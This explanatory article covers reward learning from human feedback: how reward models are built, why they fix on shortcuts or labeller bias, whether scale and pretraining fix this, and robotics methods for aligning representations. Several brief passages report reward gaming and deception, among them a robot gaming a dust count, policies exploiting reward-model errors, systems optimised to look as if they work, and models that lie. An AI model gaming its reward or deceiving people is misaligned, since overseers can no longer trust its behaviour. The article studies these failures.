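# Whether scale and pretraining remove the mismatch between human and machine representations in reward learning

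## Reward learning and what a representation mismatch is

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a goal from human feedback instead of having a programmer specify it as a formula. These methods produce a reward model, which gives a response or a piece of behaviour a numerical score for how good it is. Developers train a second system, such as a chatbot or a robot controller, to produce whatever earns a high score. A reward model can fit its training feedback well even though its scores depend on things people do not care about, such as the length of an answer. Researchers disagree about whether this problem will fade as models grow and learn from more data before they receive human feedback. Some expect it to. Others think developers must deliberately teach a model which aspects of a task people attend to. Still others think large models already encode those aspects,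 but that ordinary feedback does not make the reward depend on them.

### From comparisons to a number

Many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. They showed people two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors answered in three to five seconds. One neural network learned to assign rewards that agreed with these choices, and a second learned by trial and error to maximise that reward. With about an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

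OpenAI applied the same idea to text in its InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

To turn comparisons into scores, both projects used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

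$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a person prefers $y_1$, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability that the person prefers $y_1$ is 50%. It rises to about 73% if $y_1$ scores 1 point higher, and to about 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

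Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{w}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{l})\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $y_i^{w}$ and $y_i^{l}$ are the winning and losing responses in the $i$-th comparison, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable parameters of the reward model $r_\theta$. A pair adds about 0.13 to the sum if the model scores the winner 2 points higher than the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points lower.

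The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The formula also rests on assumptions that often fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several, including that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, and that it doesn't matter which annotator gave the answer.

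More important here, the loss has no term for the reason behind a choice. A feature is one aspect of the input, such as correctness, length or distance to an obstacle. If the better answers in the training set are also always longer, a score that tracks word count can order every pair as well as one that tracks correctness.

### Features from a designer and features from data

A representation is the internal encoding of an input that a model or person uses to make a judgement. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) illustrate the idea in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* with a robot carrying a coffee mug. The relevant aspects of this task are the efficiency of the path, the angle of the mug and the distance to the user's belongings.

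A designer can write those three features into the software and let the robot learn only a weight for each. The reward is then a weighted sum, and a few human corrections may be enough to set the weights. Early work on learning from preferences mostly took this form. But the designer has to anticipate every feature that matters to the user. If the user also dislikes noise and no feature measures noise, no choice of weights will express that.

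The alternative is to learn the reward end to end. A neural network receives raw camera images or text and outputs a score, and training has to discover which features matter while also learning how to combine them. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) shows why this takes so much data. Suppose a person guides the arm around a laptop so that a spill would miss it. The demonstration also fits a wish to keep the cup upright, or a preference for curved paths. A reward for curved paths would reproduce the demonstration, but could send the cup over the laptop once someone moved the laptop. Curvature is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in training but is not what the person cares about. It fails under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training.

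### Turning a language model into a reward model

End-to-end learning looks more feasible when the network has already learned a good deal. Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge body of text, which produces the base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific data set.

As the network reads a text, its last layer produces a long list of numbers at each token, the hidden state. In an ordinary language model, a final "unembedding" layer converts the hidden state into a prediction of the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove that layer and attach a scalar head in its place:

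$$r_\theta(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + b$$

The vector $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state at the last token of the response, $w$ has one weight for each entry of $h(x,y)$, and $b$ is a constant. The InstructGPT team built its reward model this way. It used a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters because training a reward model with 175 billion could be unstable. Fine-tuning on comparisons usually changes the whole network as well as $w$ and $b$.

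Reward learning does not have to change the language model. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) left the language model untouched and trained only a small predictor, with fewer than 0.6 million parameters, on its hidden states. The predictor matched fine-tuned reward models on a harmlessness data set but did worse than a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters on a helpfulness data set. The preference labels came from another reward model, not from people, so the results are weak evidence about human judgement. They do suggest that pretraining can supply much of the information needed to score preferences, and that fine-tuning sometimes adds to it.

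The head also loses information. The hidden state may have thousands of entries, but the score depends only on its component along $w$. If a change in correctness moves $h$ at right angles to $w$, the score does not change, however clearly $h$ encodes correctness. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) similarly criticizes compressing a rich hidden state into a single number. A feature is therefore *available* if it can be read off the representation, and *used* if changing it changes the reward.

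### A formal definition of alignment

Bobu and colleagues turned the idea of matching representations into a formula in their 2024 paper:

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s}\big\|F^\top \phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H)\big\|_2^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

The functions $\phi_R$ and $\phi_H$ are the robot's and the human's representations. Each $s$ is a sequence of world states, $o_R$ is what the robot's sensors detect of it, and $o_H$ is what the human perceives of it. The matrix $F$ maps one representation linearly to the other. $\dim(\Phi_R)$ is the dimension of the robot's representation space, and $\lambda$ is the weight the designer gives it. A higher $\psi$ means better alignment.

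The sum is a recovery error, the total error left by the best linear map from the robot's encoding to the human's. If the robot encodes nothing about the tilt of the mug, no map can recover the tilt and the error stays high. The map must be linear because the human's representation should be *easy* to recover, and a very flexible map might need a great many human labels to fit. The second term penalises the size of the robot's representation. Raw camera pixels may contain everything a person attends to, but they also contain irrelevant details such as the wallpaper, and a learned reward could come to depend on any of them by accident.

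A low recovery error shows that the right features are available, but not that the reward uses them, because the reward does not appear in the formula. Suppose people judge answers by correctness alone, and the model's representation has two entries, correctness and length. $F$ picks out the first entry, so the error is zero. Two rewards built on this representation, one equal to correctness and the other equal to length, would get the same $\psi$. The penalty for the extra dimension is also the same for both.

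The choice of test inputs can mislead as well. Researchers can't test every state of the world, so they use a sample, in which features are often correlated. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, give the example of shape and texture in natural photographs. The two correlate so strongly that a person who relies on shape and a network that relies on texture can look more alike than they are.

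Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, know from their work with probes that a network may not use all the information available in it. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a feature from a hidden state. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe that predicts whether a language model's code will pass its tests before the model has written any of it. The probe scores 0.881 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while prompt length alone scores 0.657. The hidden state therefore carries information about whether the code will pass, but the probe cannot show whether anything later in the network depends on that information.

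In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found that the information a probe can decode from a model may differ from the information the model uses. They fine-tuned an image model to count objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the image patches containing objects more than 90% of the time, but replacing the activations at those patches with activations from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count poorly, but the same kind of swap changed the answer. The experiment used one small model and images of black squares and rectangles, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is in reward models, but it is enough to show that a decodable feature isn't necessarily used. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as editing the feature in the input or erasing it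 from the hidden state, and then checking whether the score changes.

### Three faults under one name

A representation mismatch occurs when a learned reward depends on different features than people's considered judgement does. At least three faults fit that description, and scale will not affect them all in the same way. "Scale" can mean a larger model, more pretraining data and compute, or more preference data.

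The robot's representation may lack a feature the person cares about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a person who pushes a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's features do not include distance to the table. A standard learning algorithm will still treat the push as evidence about the features it does have, so it can learn a preference the person never held. A larger model and broader pretraining could in principle help, since a network that has processed enough scenes may encode height above a table without a designer specifying it. But the same researchers warn that even complex models may not cover everything a person might want. Training also cannot recover information that the sensors never recorded.

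In other cases the feature is available but the output gives it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) demonstrated this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a pretrained image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which the background always matched the bird. When the test also included mismatched pictures, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 38.4%. When they replaced the background with plain grey, worst-group accuracy was 94%, almost the same as for a network trained on balanced pictures. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its output gave more weight to the background. The equivalent in a reward model is a head that puts more weight on length than on correctness.

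More pretraining does not address this fault directly, because the model already represents the right feature, and the bird classifier relied on the background despite its pretraining. It might help indirectly by making the right feature easier to fit than the shortcut. More preference data helps if it includes conflict pairs, in which the shortcut favours one response and the human-relevant feature favours the other. Adding more comparisons in which the longer answer is also the better one would not resolve the ambiguity. Kirichenko and colleagues greatly improved accuracy on the mismatched pictures by retraining only the last layer on a small set of images in which background and bird were no longer correlated.

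Under label bias, a reward model learns the wrong reward by fitting its data accurately. For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that labelers may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and a model trained on those labels can learn to score confidence highly. More labels average out random disagreement, which is common (InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time), but they don't remove a bias that most labelers share. More data of the same kind only makes the estimate of that bias more precise, and a larger model can reproduce it more exactly. Correcting it requires different labels, for instance from people with the time or expertise to check the answer.

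The usual accuracy test will not expose this fault either. The InstructGPT team trained reward models on some groups of labelers and tested them on a group left out. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% on the training groups to 69.6% on the held-out group. This is good evidence that the models had learned more than the quirks of particular labelers, but a preference for confident answers shared by all the groups would have raised both figures.

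## The view that scale and pretraining will close the gap

Researchers who expect scale to remove the mismatch often argue from the history of AI. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to maximise a reward), used this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) to argue that methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

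### The lesson from chess, speech and vision

The program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Vision researchers once programmed computers to look for edges and simple shapes, but neural networks that learn their own features now perform much better.

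In each case, according to Sutton, built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off and a method that scales with computation overtakes it. He says researchers keep building in knowledge because they plan as if computing power were fixed, when it grows enormously over slightly more than the length of a typical project. He also thinks the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should therefore build in only the methods that can discover them.

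If this view is right, hand-built features give only a temporary advantage in reward learning. A team that teaches a robot to represent the distance between a cup and a table may get a better reward function now, but a larger network trained on more video should eventually learn that feature, along with many that the team never thought of.

The history of chess programs is more mixed than Sutton's essay suggests. In a reply to Sutton, Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, examined about 200 million positions per second but evaluated them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert chess knowledge. AlphaZero later learned chess with no hand-made features, which supports Sutton, but Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Developers therefore can't rely on a rule about what wins "ultimately" to decide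 what to do for the next five or ten years.

### Does reward learning have a scoreboard?

*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) applied the lesson to rewards, arguing that researchers have to stop writing reward functions by hand. Its examples show how much human judgement goes into them. OpenAI's team for the video game Dota 2 combined many signals from the game and chose their weights partly by opinion. When the team rewarded only winning and losing, training was about ten times slower and partly stalled. Sony's racing agent, rewarded for progress around the track, learned to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a collision, so its designers added a reward for passing.

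As a remedy, Mathewson proposes collecting very large sets of human judgements and learning rewards from them. Others have since scaled up the training of reward models. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) pretrain a reward model to measure the difference between two policies (rules for choosing actions). *GRAM* (2025) describes a reward model that learns from unlabelled data before it is trained on human labels, and WorldPM scales up preference training using comparisons from public forums.

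In Sutton's examples, more computation helped because researchers could tell, independently of their theories, which system was better. The rules of chess determine who won, and a speech recogniser's output can be compared with a transcript. In reward learning, however, the measure of success is the thing the system is trying to learn. Held-out human comparisons share the biases of the training labels, so a larger model may predict them better only because it has learned the labelers' habits. Some tasks, such as writing code that must pass a thorough set of tests, are closer to chess than judging whether advice is kind or an explanation is clear.

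Sutton does not claim that scaling language models will solve this. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) cites the same remark and asks whether language models really succeed by doing without human knowledge. Sutton also made a point close to the worry about shortcuts. He told Patel that when a problem has several solutions, nothing in gradient descent, the standard training procedure for neural networks, makes it find one that generalizes well.

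*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI systems should learn from measured consequences, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, because experts who judge an action in advance cannot reward a strategy whose value they don't recognize. The reward would still be learned, since the paper suggests using a neural network to choose which measurements serve the user's goal and fine-tuning it on feedback such as the user's satisfaction. This would tie the reward more closely to real outcomes, but the network could still learn to give weight to the wrong measurements.

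### Wentworth's route from prediction to values

The bitter lesson does not explain how a better predictor would come to score behaviour as people do. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a mechanism in *Alignment By Default* (2020).

Wentworth begins with a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, so it must contain their values somewhere, but nobody could point to them. He calls the way a model represents a concept the concept's embedding, and in this simulation the embedding of values is hopelessly complicated. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet real neural networks often encode "tree" very simply, as the activity of one neuron or as a direction in the activations of a few neurons.

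Wentworth argues that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. An observer across a field cannot detect the exact position of each molecule in a trunk, because noise in the air between them wipes out that information. A predictor with limited capacity cannot track all the molecules, so it keeps the summary. Different learners should arrive at similar summaries, since the world largely determines which information survives the distance. "Human" should be a natural abstraction for the same reason, and Wentworth suggests that it includes people's values, much as "tree" includes a branching pattern. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction end up with a simple embedding of human values.

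The second half of the argument concerns labels, which, like any data about what people want, are only a proxy for it. Suppose developers fine-tune a pretrained model on labels so noisy that they could reflect either human values or quirks of the labelling process. If the model already has a simple encoding of human values, using that encoding is an easy way to score well. The model would then use its encoding of human values to predict the labels, even though the labels were meant to be a proxy for those values.

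This would remedy label bias, because the learner would fail to fit the bias. But it only works if the labels are good enough to point to human values and too poor to teach the learner how the labelling process works. Wentworth calls this range of label quality a window and warns that it may not exist.

Suppose, for illustration, that a labelling habit favours the wrong answer in 2% of comparisons, and that labellers usually follow the habit. A set of 500 comparisons contains about 10 such cases, which ordinary disagreement between labellers could easily hide. A set of one million contains about 20,000, and a capable learner would probably find the pattern. On Wentworth's account, more preference data can therefore make the reward worse. More pretraining could help or hurt, because a model that predicts text well may encode "what a rater would approve of" as simply as "what is good for people".

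Wentworth himself put the chance of alignment by this path at only 10 to 20%, given a simple embedding. His overall estimate was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He expected the main failure to be a system optimized to look as if it works, because developers keep whatever seems to work.

He later clarified that he is confident only about the inputs to human values, such as trees, cars and other people. He is much less sure that values themselves are natural abstractions, because they vary more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. This considerably weakens the argument as applied to reward learning, because a model could represent everything people care about without representing how they trade those things off. A reviewer of the essay restated the argument in a form that is consistent with this clarification. If values are simpler to express in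 pretrained features than in raw data, a learner needs fewer labels, though it still needs some and can still learn the wrong values from them.

### A reward function already inside the model

If pretraining teaches a model enough about human preferences, developers might not need preference labels at all. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Generalist Reward Models* that any model trained to predict the next token contains a latent reward function.

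They treat writing as a series of decisions. The state $s_h$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action $a_h$ is the next token, and taking the action appends that token to the text. The network gives each possible token a score $f(s,a)$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(f(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(f(s,a')/\alpha\big)}$$

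The constant $\alpha$ controls how strongly the model favours high-scoring tokens, and it is 1 in ordinary training.

A branch of reinforcement learning uses the same formula, with the action value $Q(s,a)$ in place of $f$. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. The formula gives the agent's best policy when it also earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. Li and colleagues use a version that looks for the $Q$ that makes the recorded actions most probable. Next-token prediction solves the same optimization problem, with logits in place of $Q$ and tokens in place of actions, so the logits can be read as action values.

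An equation called the inverse soft Bellman operator then turns action values into rewards:

$$r(s_h,a_h) = Q(s_h,a_h) - V(s_{h+1}), \qquad V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

$V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. The reward for a token is the value of choosing it minus the value of the state it leads to. Over a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the intermediate state values cancel. Taking the value after the last token as zero, this leaves:

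$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula with $\alpha = 1$ gives:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x) + \pi(y_2 \mid x)}$$

In other words, the latent reward prefers whichever response the model was more likely to write.

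That is a good measure of quality only if people tend to write good responses. The proof that this reward approximates the true one assumes that the training text comes from an expert whose behaviour is optimal for the true reward, apart from the bonus for variety. Web text also contains spam, mistakes and people arguing in bad faith. If the assumption fails, the formula rewards typical text. Suppose 70% of the answers to some question repeat a popular misconception and 30% correct it. A model that has learned those frequencies will prefer the misconception with a probability of 70%, and a larger model will only learn the frequencies more exactly. The formula also tends to favour short answers, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole response or at best leaves it unchanged.

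The guarantee is weak even when the assumption holds. Li and colleagues show that the latent reward's preference probabilities differ from the true ones by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$, where $H$ is the number of tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token. For a response of 200 tokens with $\alpha = 1$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

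The method does better in practice than this suggests. On RM-Bench, a test in which a reward model picks the better of two responses, it averaged 70.2%, against 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on preference data. On the hard pairs, conflict pairs in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, it scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing. The trained models scored between 37.7% and 56.1% on these pairs. The test used a version of the Qwen model that had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the method's scores can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

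The latent reward also changes with the prompt. When Li and colleagues gave the model instructions written for literature and art, it chose correctly in 63% of comparisons from that field but only 32% of academic ones. This is useful for personalization, but pretraining then supplies many possible rewards, and someone still has to pick one. *LC-ERD* (2026), which repeats the derivation, describes the recovered reward as a measure of the data's logical consistency, which is much narrower than human approval. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* provides some evidence against computing rewards this way. It examines a related type of reward model, which gets its score from the language model without adding a scalar head. Such models tend to generalize worse to unfamiliar inputs than models with a scalar head.

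### Pretraining as most of the work of alignment

Harry Law's essay *Alignment By Default?* (2026), published by the Cosmos Institute, applies the view to the behaviour of language models as a whole. It argues that pretraining gives a model a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer and how ideas like help and harm relate. Human text is full of promises, accusations and excuses, and a model cannot predict it well without learning how these work. Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, then selects from behaviour the model has already learned. If this is right, alignment should improve as models grow, even without extra effort in post-training.

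Law cites a March 2026 study that compared how well base models and their post-trained versions predicted people's decisions in strategic games. Base models were better by nearly 10 to 1 in games with several rounds, where players can reciprocate and retaliate, while post-trained models were better in one-shot games. This is evidence that pretraining captures how people behave, but weaker evidence that it captures how they think they *should* behave, which is what a reward model needs.

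One objection is that a system can model a norm without following it, just as an actor can play a saint without being one. Law accepts that models inherit "all of us", including bluffing and corner-cutting, and replies that this inheritance is what makes post-training work. That seems right, but it means the outcome depends on what post-training selects. A model that has learned to recognise honesty can also recognise flattery, and preference labels could reward either.

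Law also proposes two findings that would refute the view. One is that base models show no tendency towards human behaviour that varies with the framing of the prompt. The other is that post-training aligns a system trained without human-generated data as easily as it aligns a language model. Neither would help much with reward models, because both test whether pretraining contributes anything. Someone who thinks pretraining supplies the right features but preference data fails to select them would also expect the view to pass these tests.

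What a model learns in pretraining may matter as much as how much it learns. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about aligned and misaligned AI, and concluded that such text can cause the behaviour it describes. They also point to earlier evidence that models resist further training and revert towards tendencies from pretraining. This is useful if those tendencies are good, but it undoes fine-tuning meant to correct bad ones.

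Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default*, is more confident, arguing that models learn what is good and bad in pretraining and that training on values quickly pushes them towards the good. The essay's most relevant evidence is an experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who trained probes to detect lies, built a reward from the probes and trained a language model on that reward. The rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%, even though they never updated the probes while training the model. A reward based on a simple reading of a model's hidden states therefore held up under optimization, at least in one setting and for one feature.

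### Four premises

These arguments hold for reward models only if four conditions are true, each of which depends on the earlier ones. Wentworth's 70% estimate applies roughly to the first two, and his 10 to 20% estimate applies to the others.

1. Large pretrained models represent the concepts people use to judge quality. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models are converging on a shared representation of the world, bears on this, as do studies that compare models' concepts with people's. Agreement between models is not enough, since they could all differ from people in the same way.

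2. Those concepts are easy to read off, so that a simple function can recover them from a modest number of labels. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) offers some support: classifiers trained on the hidden states of general language models were good at telling correct reasoning from incorrect. The researchers still needed labelled examples to find the signal.

3. Preference training selects those concepts over shortcuts that fit the labels equally well or better. High accuracy on ordinary comparisons cannot establish this, but conflict pairs and interventions on single features can.

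4. The selection survives distribution shift and optimization. A reward model that overrates one response in a million will look almost perfect on a test set, but a policy trained to maximise its score is searching for exactly those responses.

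## The view that representations must be aligned on purpose

Some robotics researchers reject the first of these premises. After reviewing more than 100 papers on robot learning, Bobu and colleagues concluded in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that it is "unreasonable to assume that robot and human representations will naturally align". They want developers to teach a robot the task and, as a separate goal, what people pay attention to.

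When a person corrects a robot, the correction reflects the person's representation, but the robot interprets it using its own. If the two differ, the robot can learn the wrong reward even from good feedback. The 2024 paper argues that none of the usual representations avoids this problem, because a designer's list of features will be incomplete and a network needs a massive amount of varied data to learn the right features.

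The argument therefore depends on data being scarce. The same paper notes that language and vision systems perform well across many tasks because they train on very large data sets, which robotics lacks. If pretraining makes up for this lack of data, the argument becomes much weaker.

### Four requirements and their cost

Bobu and colleagues set four requirements for a robot's representation:

1. It captures everything relevant to the task. A cleaning robot that represents only how much dust it collects fails this test, because it can score well by dumping dust and sweeping it up again.
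2. It leaves out irrelevant details that a reward could come to depend on.
3. People can teach it without much time or effort.
4. People can understand it.

Their formula for alignment directly covers the first three. The fourth largely follows, because a robot that can translate its representation into human terms can show people examples of the translation.

These requirements conflict, and each kind of representation demands human work somewhere:

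| Representation | Main weakness | Where the human effort goes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Irrelevant detail | Collecting large, varied task data |
| List of features | Missing features | Specifying or teaching each feature |
| Learned embedding | May encode the wrong things | Designing training tasks or labelling examples |
| Graph of objects and relations | Missing objects or relations | Building and maintaining the graph |

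The paper concludes that more structure improves alignment but requires more human effort. Few studies have measured this. In one, an embedding trained partly on human data was up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. In another, features that people taught one at a time had about a third of the alignment error of raw observations, but the advantage disappeared when the features were noisy, so structure helps only if it is correct.

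### Teaching a missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets the user add a feature when the robot needs one, so the designer doesn't have to supply every feature in advance. Suppose a robot carries a cup over a laptop and the user pushes its arm away. If the robot estimates that its existing features explain the push poorly, it prompts the user for "feature traces". The user gives a trace by moving the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from directly above the laptop to a safe distance.

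These traces train a network $\phi_\psi$ that maps each state $s$ to a number between 0 and 1. Earlier states in a trace should get higher numbers than later ones. The method uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, with feature values in place of rewards:

$$P(s \succ s') = \sigma\big(\phi_\psi(s) - \phi_\psi(s')\big)$$

$$L(\psi) = -\sum_{(s,s',y)} \Big[y\log P(s \succ s') + (1-y)\log\big(1-P(s \succ s')\big)\Big]$$

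The label $y$ is 1 if $s$ comes before $s'$ in a trace. It is 0.5 if both are starting points or both are end points of different traces, because those should get similar values. A trace of 39 states, the average in the experiments, yields 741 ordered pairs, so ten traces provide over 7,000 comparisons. The robot adds the resulting new feature to its list and then uses the original push to decide how much weight to give it.

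The team tested the method on a real robot arm in three tasks, each with one feature missing. It produced more accurate rewards than a neural network that learned from full demonstrations, at every amount of data tested. In a simulator, 12 volunteers taught features that were much closer to the experts' than to untrained ones. Rewards built on the volunteers' features also beat those learned from expert demonstrations.

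However, the experimenters told the volunteers which features to teach, so the study doesn't show that people can identify a missing feature themselves. Some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to demonstrate by moving an arm. Spurious correlations also caused problems for the network when it received both the positions and orientations of the arm, so the team gave it only one or the other. This removed some irrelevant information by hand, which is part of what the method should do itself.

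### Learning what people find similar

People cannot always name the features they care about. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ask them the easier question of which two of three robot movements are most alike. Two movements may look different but both stay close to the table and far from the laptop. A person who cares about those distances will group them together.

The answers train a network $\phi$ that converts each movement $\xi$ into a short list of numbers. Let $\xi_A$ and $\xi_P$ be the similar pair and $\xi_N$ the odd one out. The loss is:

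$$L = \max\big(\|\phi(\xi_A)-\phi(\xi_P)\|_2^2 - \|\phi(\xi_A)-\phi(\xi_N)\|_2^2 + m,\; 0\big)$$

The margin $m$ sets how much closer the two similar movements should be to each other than to the third. With a margin of 1, the loss is zero if the squared distance is 1 between the similar pair and 4 to the third movement. If those squared distances are 3 and 2, the loss is 2, so training pulls the similar pair together and pushes the third movement away. Each answer counts twice, with the two similar movements swapping roles.

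The output is a representation without a reward. Developers then train a reward on top of it from ordinary preference comparisons. Two users can share the same representation even if one wants the cup near the laptop and the other wants it far away.

In simulations, the team trained representations on equal numbers of either similarity answers or preference answers. With 1,000 answers, similarity training made the true features easier to recover and led to rewards that better predicted new preferences. With only 100, it gave no clear advantage on the more complex robot arm. An untrained network was often a better starting point than one trained on preferences. The researchers suggest that preference training had taught the network features that merely correlated with the answers.

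Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each. Their shared representation predicted the two relevant features about twice as well as an untrained network, and it helped predict the preferences of people whose similarity answers the team had left out. The gain in predicting preferences was smaller than in simulation. The experimenters had explained the two features beforehand, which they acknowledge "almost engineered" the participants' representations.

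The comparisons in these experiments used small networks trained from scratch, so they do not show that either method beats a large pretrained model. Bobu and colleagues present similarity questions as a complement to self-supervised learning, which learns from unlabelled data. Self-supervised learning could remove many irrelevant features, and human answers could then refine the result.

### Do human-like representations make values easier to learn?

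*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a coffee. People rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted actions rated below 50 as bad. In each round, a learning agent chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to its human rating.

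Each agent had a fixed table of similarities between actions. After a penalty for stealing a quarter, it also lowered its estimates for actions that the table listed as similar. With a good table, it could avoid many harmful actions without trying them.

The team first ran simulations with artificial moral scores. They built a similarity table from the scores, then corrupted it by replacing the scores of up to 50 actions with random ones. Across more than 2,300 runs, agents with less corrupted tables took fewer immoral actions (correlations of −0.70 to −0.80 for three learning algorithms) and needed fewer rounds of feedback before they reliably chose the best available action (−0.61 to −0.74). Agents with badly corrupted tables did worse than a standard method that doesn't use similarity. But this test made alignment look especially useful, because the uncorrupted table was derived from the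 same scores the agent had to learn.

A second experiment avoided that problem. The researchers asked 200 people how similar the actions were in general, and gave the agents similarity tables from 20 language models. The tables matched the human ratings to different degrees. The agents learned from 25 actions and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. On the new actions, agents whose tables matched the human ratings more closely tended to earn higher moral scores (a correlation of 0.63) and choose fewer bad actions (−0.69).

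During learning, however, better-aligned agents took slightly more bad actions (0.14). Wynn and colleagues explain that these agents took more actions rated just below 50 but far fewer severely bad ones. Only the simulations provide evidence that alignment reduces the feedback needed, because every agent in the second experiment had 1,000 rounds to learn.

In a control experiment, agents learning morality took about 38 bad actions in 1,000 rounds when they used people's similarity ratings, compared with 594 when they used a table based only on the length of each description. When the team rewarded length instead, the length table worked better during learning.

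The researchers also gave the task directly to nine large language models. Most, including GPT-4, averaged fewer than one immoral action per run, even though GPT-4's similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.40 with people's. Across the models, alignment correlated only weakly with reward (0.1). A model can therefore do well on this task without judging similarity much as people do. The researchers attribute the high scores to extensive training on human preferences, so the scores are not evidence that pretraining alone is enough.

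*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) reports a U-shaped relationship between a model's alignment with human representations and how well it learns from a few examples. Moving a model part of the way towards human representations could therefore make it worse at learning from so few.

### Aligning concepts before values

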